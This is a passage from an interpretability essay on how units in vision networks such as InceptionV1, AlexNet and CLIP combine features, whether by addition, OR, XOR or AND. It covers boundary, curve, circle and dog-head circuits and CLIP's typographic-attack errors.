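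The answer changes if a side can be blank, meaning that it excites neither factor. With a bias of 0, fine texture beside a blank gives 1, a blank beside smooth texture gives 1, the full pattern gives 2, and two blanks give 0. The interaction term is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, compared with +2 in the table, so the parts simply add. The weights and bias are the same in both cases, and only what replaces the missing part differs.

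It is unclear whether a completely flat patch counts as blank or as very smooth texture. The published tuning curve for the factors covers wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and a flat patch has no wavelength.

The closest published work to a removal experiment was done in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons in the first cortical area for vision while mice viewed 5,100 photographs. They trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response and used the networks to synthesise images that should excite it in varied ways. They then showed the mice those images and recorded the same neurons. In many neurons, one part of the field of view responded to a texture however the texture was shifted, while the other part responded to one fixed pattern.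 In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part favoured the higher spatial frequency. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

This partly confirmed a guess made six years earlier. *Zoom In* reported that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a feature that might be found in artificial networks before it was found in a brain. The match is loose, though. On natural image patches, spatial frequency correlated only weakly with the predicted response, with a median correlation of 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

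When Ding and colleagues masked the fixed part of a neuron's best image, the response fell to 74% of its original level. Masking the texture part instead reduced it to 33%. Both parts matter, but neither is necessary for a response. The two remaining responses add up to 107%, close to the 100% for the whole image. If the neurons hardly responded with both parts masked, the interaction would be about −7%, as expected from near-addition rather than AND. These are averages over neurons, so individual neurons could behave quite differently.

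The simplified detector also predicts addition in this experiment, because a mask leaves a blank rather than the opposite texture. When Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed part with random patches of photographs, the response fell to 55%. That is lower than the 74% with a mask, as expected if the wrong content inhibits the neuron, but the comparison is rough because the two tests started from different images. Replacing the texture with another neuron's texture left 74%, well above the 33% with a mask. This is a weak test of inhibition, since most of the other neurons' textures were probably fine as well.

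For InceptionV1 itself, four drawn images per detector would cover the table, and three more with blank sides would cover the rest.

### Boundary units and the exclusive OR

The next layer, mixed3b, contains units that detect boundaries between objects. Unit 345 responds to vertical boundaries. The high-low frequency detectors for a vertical dividing line excite it along a vertical strip of its kernel, and the weights are about the same whichever side has the fine texture. Schubert and colleagues found that the weights to three other boundary units (151, 368 and 376) are also similar whichever side has the fine texture.

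Adding the outputs of two detectors with opposite preferences gives an OR, since a single place cannot be fine only on the left and fine only on the right. Using the simplified detectors with no bias, and a boundary unit that adds them:

| Left side | Right side | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector | Boundary unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | smooth | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| smooth | fine | 0 | 2 | 2 |
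| fine | fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| smooth | smooth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary unit responds when exactly one side is fine. This is XOR, and it takes two layers.

One ReLU unit cannot respond when exactly one side is fine and stay at zero when both or neither are. Suppose the unit has weight u for "left is fine", weight v for "right is fine", and bias b. Responding to one fine side requires u + b and v + b to be positive, so their sum, u + v + 2b, must be positive. Staying at zero for two fine sides and for none requires u + v + b and b to be zero or less, so their sum, which is also u + v + 2b, must be zero or less. No choice of u, v and b satisfies both conditions. Adding inputs for smooth texture doesn't help, because "smooth" is the same as "not fine" on these four images, so those inputs only change the values of u, v and b.

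The ReLU in the first step is essential because without it the two detectors would cancel. Expanded weights leave out the ReLU, so they can hide an XOR. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of unit 89 of conv2d2, which strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, even though its expanded weights to unit 345 are nearly zero. Factorising the boundary unit's weights doesn't solve this, because detectors of both polarities end up in one component. The article suggests looking at the gradient on particular images, or at the largest gradient that any image can produce, and leaves both to later work.

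The same problem limits how far back the texture factors can be traced. Schubert and colleagues also factorised the connections from conv2d1, one layer before conv2d2, by leaving out the non-linear functions in between. They write that this is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but think it still gives a reasonable idea of how an earlier unit would affect a later one if the units between them were active. The two factors they recovered from conv2d1 look much like those from conv2d2, which is encouraging, but the resemblance can't show that the units in between are active on a given photograph.

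XOR describes only one of the boundary unit's inputs. Edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines excite unit 345 as well. Fine red gravel beside fine grey gravel should therefore still produce some response through the colour contrast, although the texture detectors contribute nothing. (The mutual inhibition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which also has something of XOR about it, works by a different arrangement of weights.)

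Unlike the two polarities, these other cues can all occur at once. A bird against a blurred hedge may differ from it in colour and texture and also have a sharp outline. The contributions then add, so the boundary unit should respond more strongly than it would to any one cue. Schubert and colleagues describe the texture change as one piece of evidence that an object has ended, which is a better description than OR if no single cue is enough. We cannot tell from the weights whether a single cue is enough. The watermark suggests why requiring more than one might be useful, since a boundary unit that responded fully to any change of texture would also respond to printed text. Drawn images with a texture change but no difference in average colour or brightness would test this directly, but nobody seems to have published the boundary units' responses to them.

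High-low frequency detectors also inhibit some later units. For example, detectors at some angles and positions excite unit 314, which detects a double boundary, while others inhibit it where the object should continue unbroken. The unit roughly computes "a boundary here and no boundary there", with each condition met to a degree.

Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b by the sum of their squared weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Because the weights are squared, a unit that the detectors mainly inhibit can rank as high as one they excite. Eight of the top twenty units take part in some form of boundary detection. Schubert and colleagues call this by far the main use of the detectors, though it accounts for less than half of the top twenty. The detectors also contribute to units in mixed3b for bumps, lines, curves and a few textures.

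### The same detectors in other networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but called their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal. The later article matches individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 with their closest counterparts in InceptionV1, and these units all lie between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. Factorising the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one factor for fine texture and one for smooth texture, with nearly mirror-image grids.

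Schubert and colleagues conclude that vision networks usually form these detectors, which seems fair for networks trained on ImageNet. A different training set is a harder test, because ImageNet has many photographs of a sharp subject against a blurred background. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, they found candidates for only three directions. They also expect that an artificial dataset could be designed so that no such detectors form.

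The comparison between networks covers the detectors and the textures they combine, but not the step from detectors to boundary units. Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. They called its accuracy "abysmal", but its mixed3b layer still developed boundary units resembling those of InceptionV1. They did not trace the inputs of those units, so the exclusive OR through two opposite texture detectors has been documented only in InceptionV1.

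## Curve and circle units: is every piece of the shape required?

Mixed3b, the layer that contains the boundary units, also has a family of ten units that respond to curved lines and edges. Olah and colleagues report that these curves have a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover roughly the full 360 degrees.

A curve is convenient for testing AND because its pieces are all of one kind and a drawing program can erase any of them. Erasing one piece would reduce a curve unit's response to zero if the unit computed an AND over the pieces of its arc, but would only weaken the response if the unit added them up.

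### The wiring of a curve unit

The main inputs to a curve unit are line units and simpler curve units from the previous layer, mixed3a. Each input unit connects to the curve unit through a 5x5 grid of expanded weights. When the earlier and later units prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights trace out the later unit's curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The earlier unit responds to a short stretch of curve, so a stretch anywhere along the arc raises the later unit's response. Olah and colleagues call this looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

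A curve's direction changes along its length, so an earlier unit whose orientation differs slightly from the later unit's often has stronger positive weights towards the end of the arc that it matches better. Earlier units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the whole arc.

This inhibition may correct a flaw in the mixed3a units, which, unlike the mixed3b units, also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. Suppose an early unit A gives 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and a unit B does the reverse. A later unit that computes A − B gets 0.8 for A's curve and −0.8 for the opposite one. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, which removes the weak response while the main one falls only from 1 to 0.8.

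As with the car unit, the grids can't show how many pieces are enough, because that also depends on the bias. For example, a simplified curve unit might detect five pieces of arc, each adding 1. With no bias, it outputs 5 for the whole arc and 4 when one piece is missing. With a bias of −4.5, it outputs 0.5 for the whole arc and 0 if any piece is missing.

The learned units do have some threshold to overcome. On photographs, the sum before the ReLU for unit 379, one of the ten, is negative on average and rises above zero in only about 11% of cases. But this average combines the bias with inhibition from other things in the photographs, so we can't tell from it how much of an arc the unit needs.

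### Responses to drawn arcs and angles

Olah and colleagues drew curves with varied orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The units responded only near the expected orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Each unit's response follows a bell-shaped curve as orientation changes, and as one unit's response falls, the next one's rises. The best arcs raise a unit's response as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses the same kind of drawing to compare these units with curve features recovered by sparse autoencoders.

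The units tolerate a wide range of radii, but they accept a wider range of orientations when the arc is tightly curved than when it is nearly straight. This is because a full circle contains a stretch of curve in every orientation, while a straight line contains no curve. A tight arc drawn at the wrong overall angle therefore still contains a stretch at the right angle, which is apparently enough to produce some response. A strict AND over the pieces would give no response, because the rest of the arc points the wrong way.

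Drawn angles, with two straight sides meeting at a point, give more direct evidence. A curve unit responds to an angle when either side lies along a tangent to its preferred curve, even if the other side points elsewhere. It responds most when both sides lie along tangents, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. When the researchers rounded the point of the angle step by step into an arc, the strongest response rose at each step.

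These results rule out a strict AND of the two sides, but they don't establish that the sides simply add. Every angle has two sides, and a badly placed side may inhibit the unit. Computing the interaction term requires the responses to each side drawn alone and to a blank image.

Responses to photographs support the same conclusion. Olah and colleagues found that images that moderately excite the units mostly show less perfect curves or curves slightly off the preferred orientation. One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing unit 379's responses to them. He labelled a curve "imperfect" if, for example, it was too flat or an angle interrupted the arc. The imperfect curves tended to produce weaker responses than the good ones, as expected if the unit adds up evidence from parts of the curve and a defect removes some of that evidence.

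A barely visible change in an arc's orientation or curvature can shift a unit's response by several standard deviations. Comparing one whole arc with one that has pieces erased could therefore mislead. A fair test would average over many slightly shifted copies of each.

### The hand-written curve network

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of these units by building their own. They worked out an algorithm from the learned weights, then used its core ideas to write a new network from scratch. Olah calls this a "clean room reimplementation", an engineering term for rebuilding a product without copying it. The new network has hundreds of units over five layers and around 50,000 parameters, and a small Python program filled in all its weights.

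The program could be small because it relies mostly on one rule: at each step, the weights are positive along the tangents of the shape being built. The first layer contains edge filters, each tuned to one angle. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then the rough lines into cleaner lines and early curves, and finally the lines and early curves into full curve units. The program rotates the same weight pattern to make the other members of each family.

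To compare the two networks, Cammarata and colleagues measured how both sets of curve units respond to drawn curves. They report that across a range of radii and orientations the artificial units "approximate the natural ones". Olah and colleagues also stop short of claiming an exact copy, writing that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the learned units.

The clearest shortfall of the hand-written units is that they are less robust to changes in colour, brightness and texture than the learned units, which respond to a curve almost regardless of such changes. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights into the learned curve units whose role they do not understand. Some of these weights may provide the missing robustness. If so, a diagram showing only lines and early curves omits a useful part of the circuit as well as some noise.

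The copy's weights follow the rule of adding up tangent pieces, so that rule, with suitable biases, is enough to produce roughly the right responses to complete arcs. The copy is better evidence for this account of the algorithm than a picture of the weights, because a wrong account would probably have produced a network that didn't work.

It is weaker evidence about incomplete arcs. The simplified units with no bias and with a bias of −4.5 both respond most to the whole arc at the right orientation. As the arc turns, the response of the unit with the −4.5 bias falls faster, because this unit is AND-like and turns off when even a few pieces are out of place. Matching the learned units over a range of orientations therefore somewhat limits how AND-like the copy can be. Showing both networks arcs with gaps would compare them directly, and the hand-written network could be used to calculate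 a definite prediction for every gap.

### A circle unit shown one arc at a time

In InceptionV1, some later units combine curves into circles. Olah's *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* shows a small circle unit whose inputs are very early curve units. The experiment most directly relevant to AND comes from AlexNet, where Hamblin and colleagues studied unit 53 of the fourth convolutional layer (conv4:53). Its feature visualization and the photographs that activate it most both suggest that it detects concentric circles.

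They drew single 90-degree arcs and varied their radius and rotation. They fitted the drawings to the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its response at one position, and recorded the response at the central position. The recorded value can be negative, so it is the sum before the ReLU, including the bias.

The unit's responses to single arcs were broadly positive. They rose and fell in a regular pattern as the arc turned or grew, but did not require the other three quarters of the circle. In a strict AND over four arcs, any single arc would give a sum of zero or less before the ReLU, and so an output of zero. The unit responds most strongly to several concentric rings, so a quarter arc is less than a quarter of that image.

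The response varies with rotation and size, so the arcs do affect the sum, but how much a single arc contributes is less clear. If the unit's bias is positive, a blank image might also give a positive value, and part of the response to an arc would then not be due to the arc. Measuring each arc's contribution would require subtracting the response to a blank image.

Hamblin and colleagues then asked which connections produce the response. They chose one arc that excited the unit strongly and used their pruning method to keep only the kernels that mattered most for that image. They then tested this subcircuit on the full set of arcs. It still responded to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation, but no longer responded to other rotations. A second subcircuit, pruned for an arc at another rotation, responded to arcs at that rotation but not to those at the first.

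The two subcircuits had an IoU below 0.1. If each had 100 kernels, an IoU of 0.1 would mean they shared about 18. The unit therefore detects arcs at different rotations through largely separate subcircuits, but arcs of different sizes through a shared one.

The sharing across sizes partly results from the method, because pruning keeps or deletes a kernel at every position at once. A kernel kept in a subcircuit because it responds to a slanted edge near the centre will also respond to the same slant further out, where a larger arc would pass. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this property of convolution explains their results.

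The separate routes don't show whether the unit adds its arcs or requires all of them (an AND). A kernel gets a high score only if it has some output on the chosen image, and a picture of one arc leaves most detectors for the other arcs inactive, so pruning would delete their kernels in either case. The unit's positive response to one arc is the evidence against AND, and the subcircuits show where that response comes from.

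The subcircuits could still help if a researcher showed the network a whole circle and removed the kernels that belong only to one arc's subcircuit. The unit's response should fall by roughly that arc's contribution if the unit adds its arcs, and to zero if it requires every arc.

### Corners, or straight lines?

A unit that only added up inputs from arc detectors could respond to squares as well as circles. A right-angle corner touches the matching quarter arc at both ends and runs in the same direction there, so detectors for the arc might partly respond to the corner. Hamblin and colleagues suspected that the circle unit has separate connections that inhibit it when corners are present.

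To test this, they replaced the arcs with right-angle corners of matching sizes and rotations. The responses were all negative, and varied with rotation but hardly with size. Pruning for individual corners again gave subcircuits that worked across sizes, and two of these subcircuits, for corners at different rotations, had an IoU below 0.1.

"Corner" may be the wrong word for what these subcircuits detect. A subcircuit pruned for one corner was still inhibited by the same corner turned 90 degrees, whereas turning an arc that far had removed the response. Hamblin and colleagues explain that turning a right-angle corner by 90 degrees is the same as sliding one of its sides across, which still leaves one horizontal and one vertical line. A subcircuit with a detector for each line will therefore respond to all four rotations. They also optimised images to make the pruned circuits' responses as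 negative as possible, and the resulting images contained many shifted copies of perpendicular lines.

Perhaps straight lines inhibit the unit, and a corner inhibits it because it contains two of them. Drawing each side alone would test this. If each side lowers the sum by about half as much as the corner does, the unit is subtracting straight lines, not corners specifically. If one side alone has little effect but the two together have a large one, some earlier unit must be combining them in an AND-like way.

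The published responses don't show whether the inhibition subtracts from the arcs' contribution or cancels it altogether, because each drawing contained either an arc or a corner. Suppose each arc adds 1, each corner subtracts 1, and there is no bias. Replacing the quarters of a circle with corners one at a time gives sums of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so the unit still responds at half strength when one quarter is square. A unit that computed "circle AND NOT corner" would drop to zero at the first corner.

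### Adding arcs or counting to a threshold

With that reservation about corners, the description "adds up arcs and subtracts corners" fits everything Hamblin and colleagues report about this unit, and fits better than AND. The main alternative is a threshold on the number of arcs, where the unit perhaps needs any two arcs, or any three, before it responds at all.

The positive responses to single arcs seem to rule this out, but they do so only for arcs as strong as the drawn ones. Take a simplified circle unit with a bias of −1.5, in which each arc adds an amount equal to its strength. After the ReLU, the responses are:

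| Strength of each arc | One arc | Two arcs | Three arcs | Four arcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The same unit needs any one arc at strength 2, two arcs at strength 1, and all four at strength 0.4. The real unit may behave as in the top row when it sees crisp drawn arcs, and as in the second or even the third row when it sees a faint circle in a photograph, such as the rim of a plate on a pale tablecloth.

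Adding and counting overlap in a ReLU unit, but they differ above the threshold. A unit that only checked for at least two arcs would respond equally to two, three or four, whereas a unit that adds would respond more strongly to each additional arc. Testing with single arcs can't distinguish the two.

A small experiment would separate them. The experimenter would divide one ring into four quarter arcs and draw every combination: one blank image, four single arcs, six pairs, four sets of three and one complete ring. That makes 16 images for each radius. For each image, the experimenter would record the sum before the ReLU, as Hamblin and colleagues did. If the arcs simply add, the responses to the blank image and the four single arcs would predict the other 11.

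Plotting the responses against the number of arcs would show most of the answer:

- A straight line means that the arcs add.
- A jump at two or three arcs, with little change afterwards, means that the unit has access to something like a count.
- A jump only at the complete ring is AND-like.
- A rise at the first arc and a flat line after it is OR-like.

The last step before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so any bend in this plot must come from earlier layers. Replacing the negative sums with zero then shows the effect of the unit's own threshold.

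Of the six pairs of arcs, four are neighbours that join into a half circle, and two are opposite each other with gaps between. If the arcs' effects simply add, the interaction term is zero for all six pairs. A positive interaction for neighbours only would suggest that the unit responds to a long unbroken curve, perhaps because an earlier unit already detects half circles. It could also mean that loose ends inhibit the unit, since a half circle has two ends and a pair of opposite arcs has four.

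Repeating the 16 drawings at lower contrast would show where the threshold lies. At some contrast, a single arc should stop producing a positive sum, unless the bias is positive. The number of arcs needed for a positive sum at that contrast and at lower ones would show how closely the real unit matches the table.

A useful test would compare two arcs of different radii in the same quarter of the circle with two arcs from different quarters. Hamblin and colleagues found that arcs of the same rotation share their connections across sizes, so the unit may add nested arcs just as it adds arcs around a ring. If so, parallel arcs, such as those in a rainbow, could excite it strongly without forming a circle.

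## Detectors that accept several forms of one thing

The arcs of a circle appear together, so it makes sense for a circle unit to add them up. A photograph of one dog shows at most one of its left and right profiles, so a unit for dogs in general has to respond well to either. InceptionV1 has many dog units because it must tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these units that depends on which way the head faces.

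### The dog-head circuit, layer by layer

The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. In three of them, it has two pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each unit in one pathway has a mirror-image counterpart in the other.

Mixed3b contains units for fur that parts in a particular direction, which is probably an early clue to which way a head is facing. Mixed4a has units for heads facing one way, and mixed4b has units for a head with a neck attached. Later units, up to mixed4c, combine the pathways for the two directions and respond to a head facing either way.

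The weights from the head unit to the head-with-neck unit are excitatory only where the head is on the correct side of the neck. For an animal facing left, that is the left side.

In the joining step, the two kinds of head excite the joint unit from regions that extend in different directions from the centre of the kernel, which lets the snouts converge on one point. A right-facing head has its snout at its right-hand end, so the rest of the head must lie to the left for the snout to land in the centre, and the reverse is true of a left-facing head. Olah and colleagues show in their article on equivariance that the weights flip between the two directions. They found many such mirrored pairs in the middle layers, including units for snouts, S-shaped curves and a human beside an animal.

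Olah and colleagues use "unioning over cases" for the pattern in which the network detects each case separately and a later unit responds to any of them. They call a unit that responds to several cases "multifaceted", a term that also covers polysemantic units, whose cases are unrelated.

### Why a jumble would have been easier

The network uses two pathways to recognise dogs facing either way. A single unit could have done this by responding to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere under its kernel, in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues call this alternative a "jumble", and were somewhat surprised that training produced the more careful two-pathway solution.

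A simplified example shows what the extra work achieves. Suppose a snout and a neck can each be on the left or the right. In a real dog seen from the side, they are on opposite sides. The jumble unit adds 1 for a snout on either side and 1 for a neck on either side. The left-facing unit adds 1 for a snout on the left and 1 for a neck on the right, and the right-facing unit adds 1 for a snout on the right and 1 for a neck on the left. These three units each have a bias of −1. The union unit adds the outputs of the left-facing and right-facing units.

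| Snout | Neck | Jumble | Left-facing unit | Right-facing unit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right | left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The union unit responds to the two arrangements of snout and neck found in real dogs, but not to the two impossible ones. This requires an XOR of the snout and neck positions, which no single ReLU unit can compute directly from snout and neck features. The network therefore needs an earlier layer with a separate unit for each permitted arrangement.

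A detector that ignored how a dog's parts are arranged would rarely go wrong on ordinary photographs, because the parts are normally in their usual places. It would fail on scrambled pictures, and perhaps on pictures of two dogs standing close together, where one dog's snout may be beside the other's neck.

The network may use both solutions. Olah and colleagues note that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways, but they do not report how much of the response comes from these routes. If the direct routes are strong, the final units should respond fairly well to a picture of a dog's head cut into pieces and rearranged, whereas their response should fall sharply if most of it comes through the two pathways.

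### What mutual inhibition does to the union

At each step, the left and right pathways also inhibit each other. One effect is to increase the contrast between them when the head's direction is ambiguous. For example, suppose a head turned slightly to the left gives 1 to the left pathway and 0.6 to the right, and each pathway subtracts half of the other's value. The left pathway then has 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the right has 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the left value goes from less than twice the right value to seven times it.

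The inhibition also changes what happens when both cases are present at once, and this is why Olah and colleagues attribute "XOR like properties" to the circuit. Let each pathway receive 1 from its own case and lose w times the other pathway's value, and let the joint unit add the two results:

| Inhibition w | One direction | Both directions | Interaction | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
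| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | addition |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | OR |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | XOR |

Whether the circuit is closer to OR or to XOR depends on the strength of the inhibition, which Olah and colleagues do not quantify. Weak inhibition also accumulates over layers. With w = 0.3, one round reduces each pathway from 1 to 0.7 when both cases are present, and a second round reduces it to 0.49. The joint unit then gives 0.98, almost exactly what a saturating OR would give.

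ReLU is convex, but the union doesn't need to saturate on most photographs because the two cases rarely occur together. The response to a single dog is the same in all three rows of the table.

An image of two dogs nose to nose would show whether the joint unit adds its inputs or computes something nearer to OR or XOR. The dog on the left faces right and the dog on the right faces left, so both regions excite the joint unit at once. If the unit adds, it should respond about twice as strongly to the pair as to either dog alone. A response no stronger than for one dog would indicate OR, and a weaker response would indicate something nearer to XOR. The experimenter would also need to cover each dog in turn, since the second dog changes the background of the first.

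If a head seen from the front excited both pathways equally, complete inhibition would silence them both. Yet *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a pose-invariant dog-head detector that accepts heads facing left, right or straight on. Either the inhibition is partial or frontal heads activate the detector by another route, perhaps the direct one.

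Goh and colleagues note that when a unit responds to several cases, its feature visualization sometimes shows all of them at once, in a nonsensical combination, and sometimes shows only one. They suspect that mutual inhibition accounts for the difference. The table shows how it could. An image with both directions gives a larger response than an image with one only when w is below 0.5, so the optimised image should contain both directions below that value and one direction above it.

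Olah and colleagues describe the geometry in the optimised image for the pose-invariant dog unit as "not possible". If they mean that the head faces two ways, the inhibition in this circuit is probably weak. But an optimiser can place the two heads slightly apart, where they may inhibit each other less than at a single position.

### Removing one direction

In the most direct test of the circuit, from Olah's 2020 talk, the network misclassified right-facing animals after its unit for right-facing heads and necks was removed.

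A union over cases predicts this result. If left-facing and right-facing heads reach the later units through separate pathways, cutting one pathway should damage recognition in one direction only. A jumble has no unit that serves a single direction, so removing a unit could not have this one-sided effect. The result also suggests that the direct routes do not fully compensate for a lost pathway, at least for the animals he tested.

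Olah's slide omits details needed to judge how strong the evidence is, including the unit number, the number of images, and the error rates before and after the unit was removed. It also reports no control, which matters because removing a unit that contributes to many animal classes might cause errors on animals in general. The result therefore supports the union only if left-facing animals were still classified correctly. The slide refers to animals rather than dogs, so it is unclear how many species depend on the unit.

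Mirrored photographs would easily provide the missing control. Flipping a photograph of a right-facing animal produces a left-facing copy with the same breed, lighting and background. Removing the right-facing unit should impair the network's response to the original but not to the mirrored copy, and removing the left-facing unit should do the opposite. Silencing other units of similar strength in the same layer would show how much impairment to expect from any removal. Olah and colleagues planned a further article that would test their account of the circuit by editing its weights, but it seems never to have appeared.

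### Left-right tolerance without a learned union

A network can also come to treat mirrored views alike without learning weights that join them. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) studied this in AlexNet and several other networks. They rendered 3D objects from nine angles, from one profile to the other, and measured how much a layer's responses differed between each pair of views. From these differences they computed an index that is high when a layer distinguishes between views in general but not between a view and its mirror image.

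For animals, human faces, chairs, aeroplanes and tools, the index stayed below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers. It then jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from all positions. An untrained AlexNet did not show this jump. Cars and boats already scored high in the first convolutional layer, which Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute to their fronts and backs looking similar.

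The index hardly changed when Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with a plain average over positions, which has no learned weights. This suggests that the jump doesn't depend on the layer having learned to unite left and right.

Averaging a unit's responses gives the same result for an image and its mirror image when mirroring the image also mirrors the unit's grid of responses. For example, a unit that gives 3 on the left and 0 on the right for the original gives 0 and 3 for the mirror image, and the average is 1.5 both times. The network learns to produce grids that behave this way before the averaging step.

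This can't replace the joining step in the dog-head circuit. Mirroring a photograph of a dog moves the response from the left-facing unit to the right-facing one, so the average of each unit's grid changes. Only a later unit that takes input from both can cancel the difference. Farzmahdi and colleagues do show that tolerance for mirrored views is poor evidence of a union over cases when nobody has looked at the weights. But their index describes whole layers and could easily miss a handful of dog units in the middle of a network.

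### Photographs, drawings and printed names in CLIP

Left and right profiles share fur, eyes and a snout, but some units in the image network of CLIP, a model from OpenAI, respond to forms of one thing that do not look alike. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network, trained together so that an image and its caption from the internet produce matching outputs. Some versions of the image network are convolutional, and Goh and colleagues mainly studied one of these, RN50-x4.

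Unit 244 in CLIP's last convolutional layer responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to images of the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a previously recorded human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They contrast both with unit 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Other CLIP units respond to emotions, regions of the world and colours. A unit for yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon".

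The researchers drew English words as images and recorded each unit's responses to find the words that excite it. These images contain no photographs of the things the words name, so the responses show that one form alone can excite such a unit. A list of the words that excite a unit most does not show how its response to a word compares with its response to a photograph.

The responses are graded. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that excite one unit to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the images that raised its response by over 30 standard deviations related to Donald Trump, while pictures of people close to him, such as Mike Pence, excited it more weakly. The researchers therefore think of these units as topic detectors. On that view, "photograph OR drawing OR name" describes only what produces the strongest responses, and things loosely associated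 with the subject produce weaker ones.

Left and right heads are mostly mutually exclusive, but a picture of Spider-Man and his name often appear together on a comic book cover. If unit 244 adds the two, it should respond more strongly to the cover than to a picture without words. If it behaves like OR, the name should make little difference. Goh and colleagues do not report this interaction, which could be measured with only four images.

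### Errors caused by written labels

Because words alone can activate these units, a written label can change what CLIP recognises. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. In one example, they wrote "pizza" over a photograph of a chihuahua. The model's probability for "pizza" became 83.7%, and its probability for "chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

They measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, drawing the chosen text at the same eight places in each. An attack succeeded if the intended wrong class became the most likely one. The results for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features include these:

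| Text added | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The added text changed 7 to 8% of the pixels. Without it, the classifier classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly, so the errors were not simply due to a weak classifier. The rates overstate the effect of a typical word because the researchers searched for text that would work well, partly by looking for units that react strongly to words and partly by trying class names.

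Almost none of these photographs contains a waste container or a piggy bank, so the text alone is sufficient for the class, even though the rest of the picture is evidence for something else. This would be impossible if the classifier required both a picture of the object and its name.

It is less clear how much of the error passes through any one unit. In its summary of the work, OpenAI traces the piggy-bank error to unit 1330, which responds both to piggy banks and to the string of dollar signs. Silencing that unit and repeating the attack would test the claim, but neither account describes such an experiment. The eight copies of the text also matter, because a single small label might not activate the unit enough to change the class. In that case, one form is sufficient only when it is strong enough.

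Later models make the same kind of error. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% when the images contained misleading text.

### How much of CLIP's wiring is known

Olah and colleagues traced the weights for the dog heads backwards, from the joint unit to its two pathways, whereas Goh and colleagues traced CLIP's weights forwards, from the last convolutional layer to the output. Goh's team built an ImageNet classifier that used only three units per class on average, and found that a unit for birds counted towards classes including kite, magpie and albatross. They also worked out which units contribute to words for emotions. "Jealous", for instance, is roughly a unit for success plus a unit for grumpiness.

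To test these sums, they took the unit that contributes most to each emotion word and artificially raised its response while the network viewed a blank image. The score for the word rose, so a single part can raise the score without the others, as it would in a weighted sum.

None of this shows how a photograph and a printed word come to excite the same unit. CLIP might have separate earlier units for photographed spiders, drawn spiders and the word "spider", any of which can excite unit 244. That would be a union over cases, like the one for dog heads. This is a guess until someone identifies those earlier units and the weights that connect them to unit 244.

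Four years later, Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, still described the internal mechanisms of the convolutional version as underexplored compared with those of the transformer version, which uses attention instead of convolutions. They too studied the end of the network. After its last convolutional layer, the convolutional CLIP combines features from different image positions using several "attention heads". Each head computes its own weighted average, so different heads can emphasise different places.

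Bu and Gandelsman split each unit's contribution to the output by the attention head it passes through. In the network they studied, unit 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. The later part of the network can therefore partly separate cases that the unit has merged, because each head's attention also depends on information from other units.

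Replacing each contribution with a multiple of one fixed direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7% when each combination of unit and head had its own direction, but reduced it to 66.9% when each unit had only one. So a unit's effect on the output varies more than it would if the unit simply passed on the result of an OR, though the simplified model keeps most of its accuracy.

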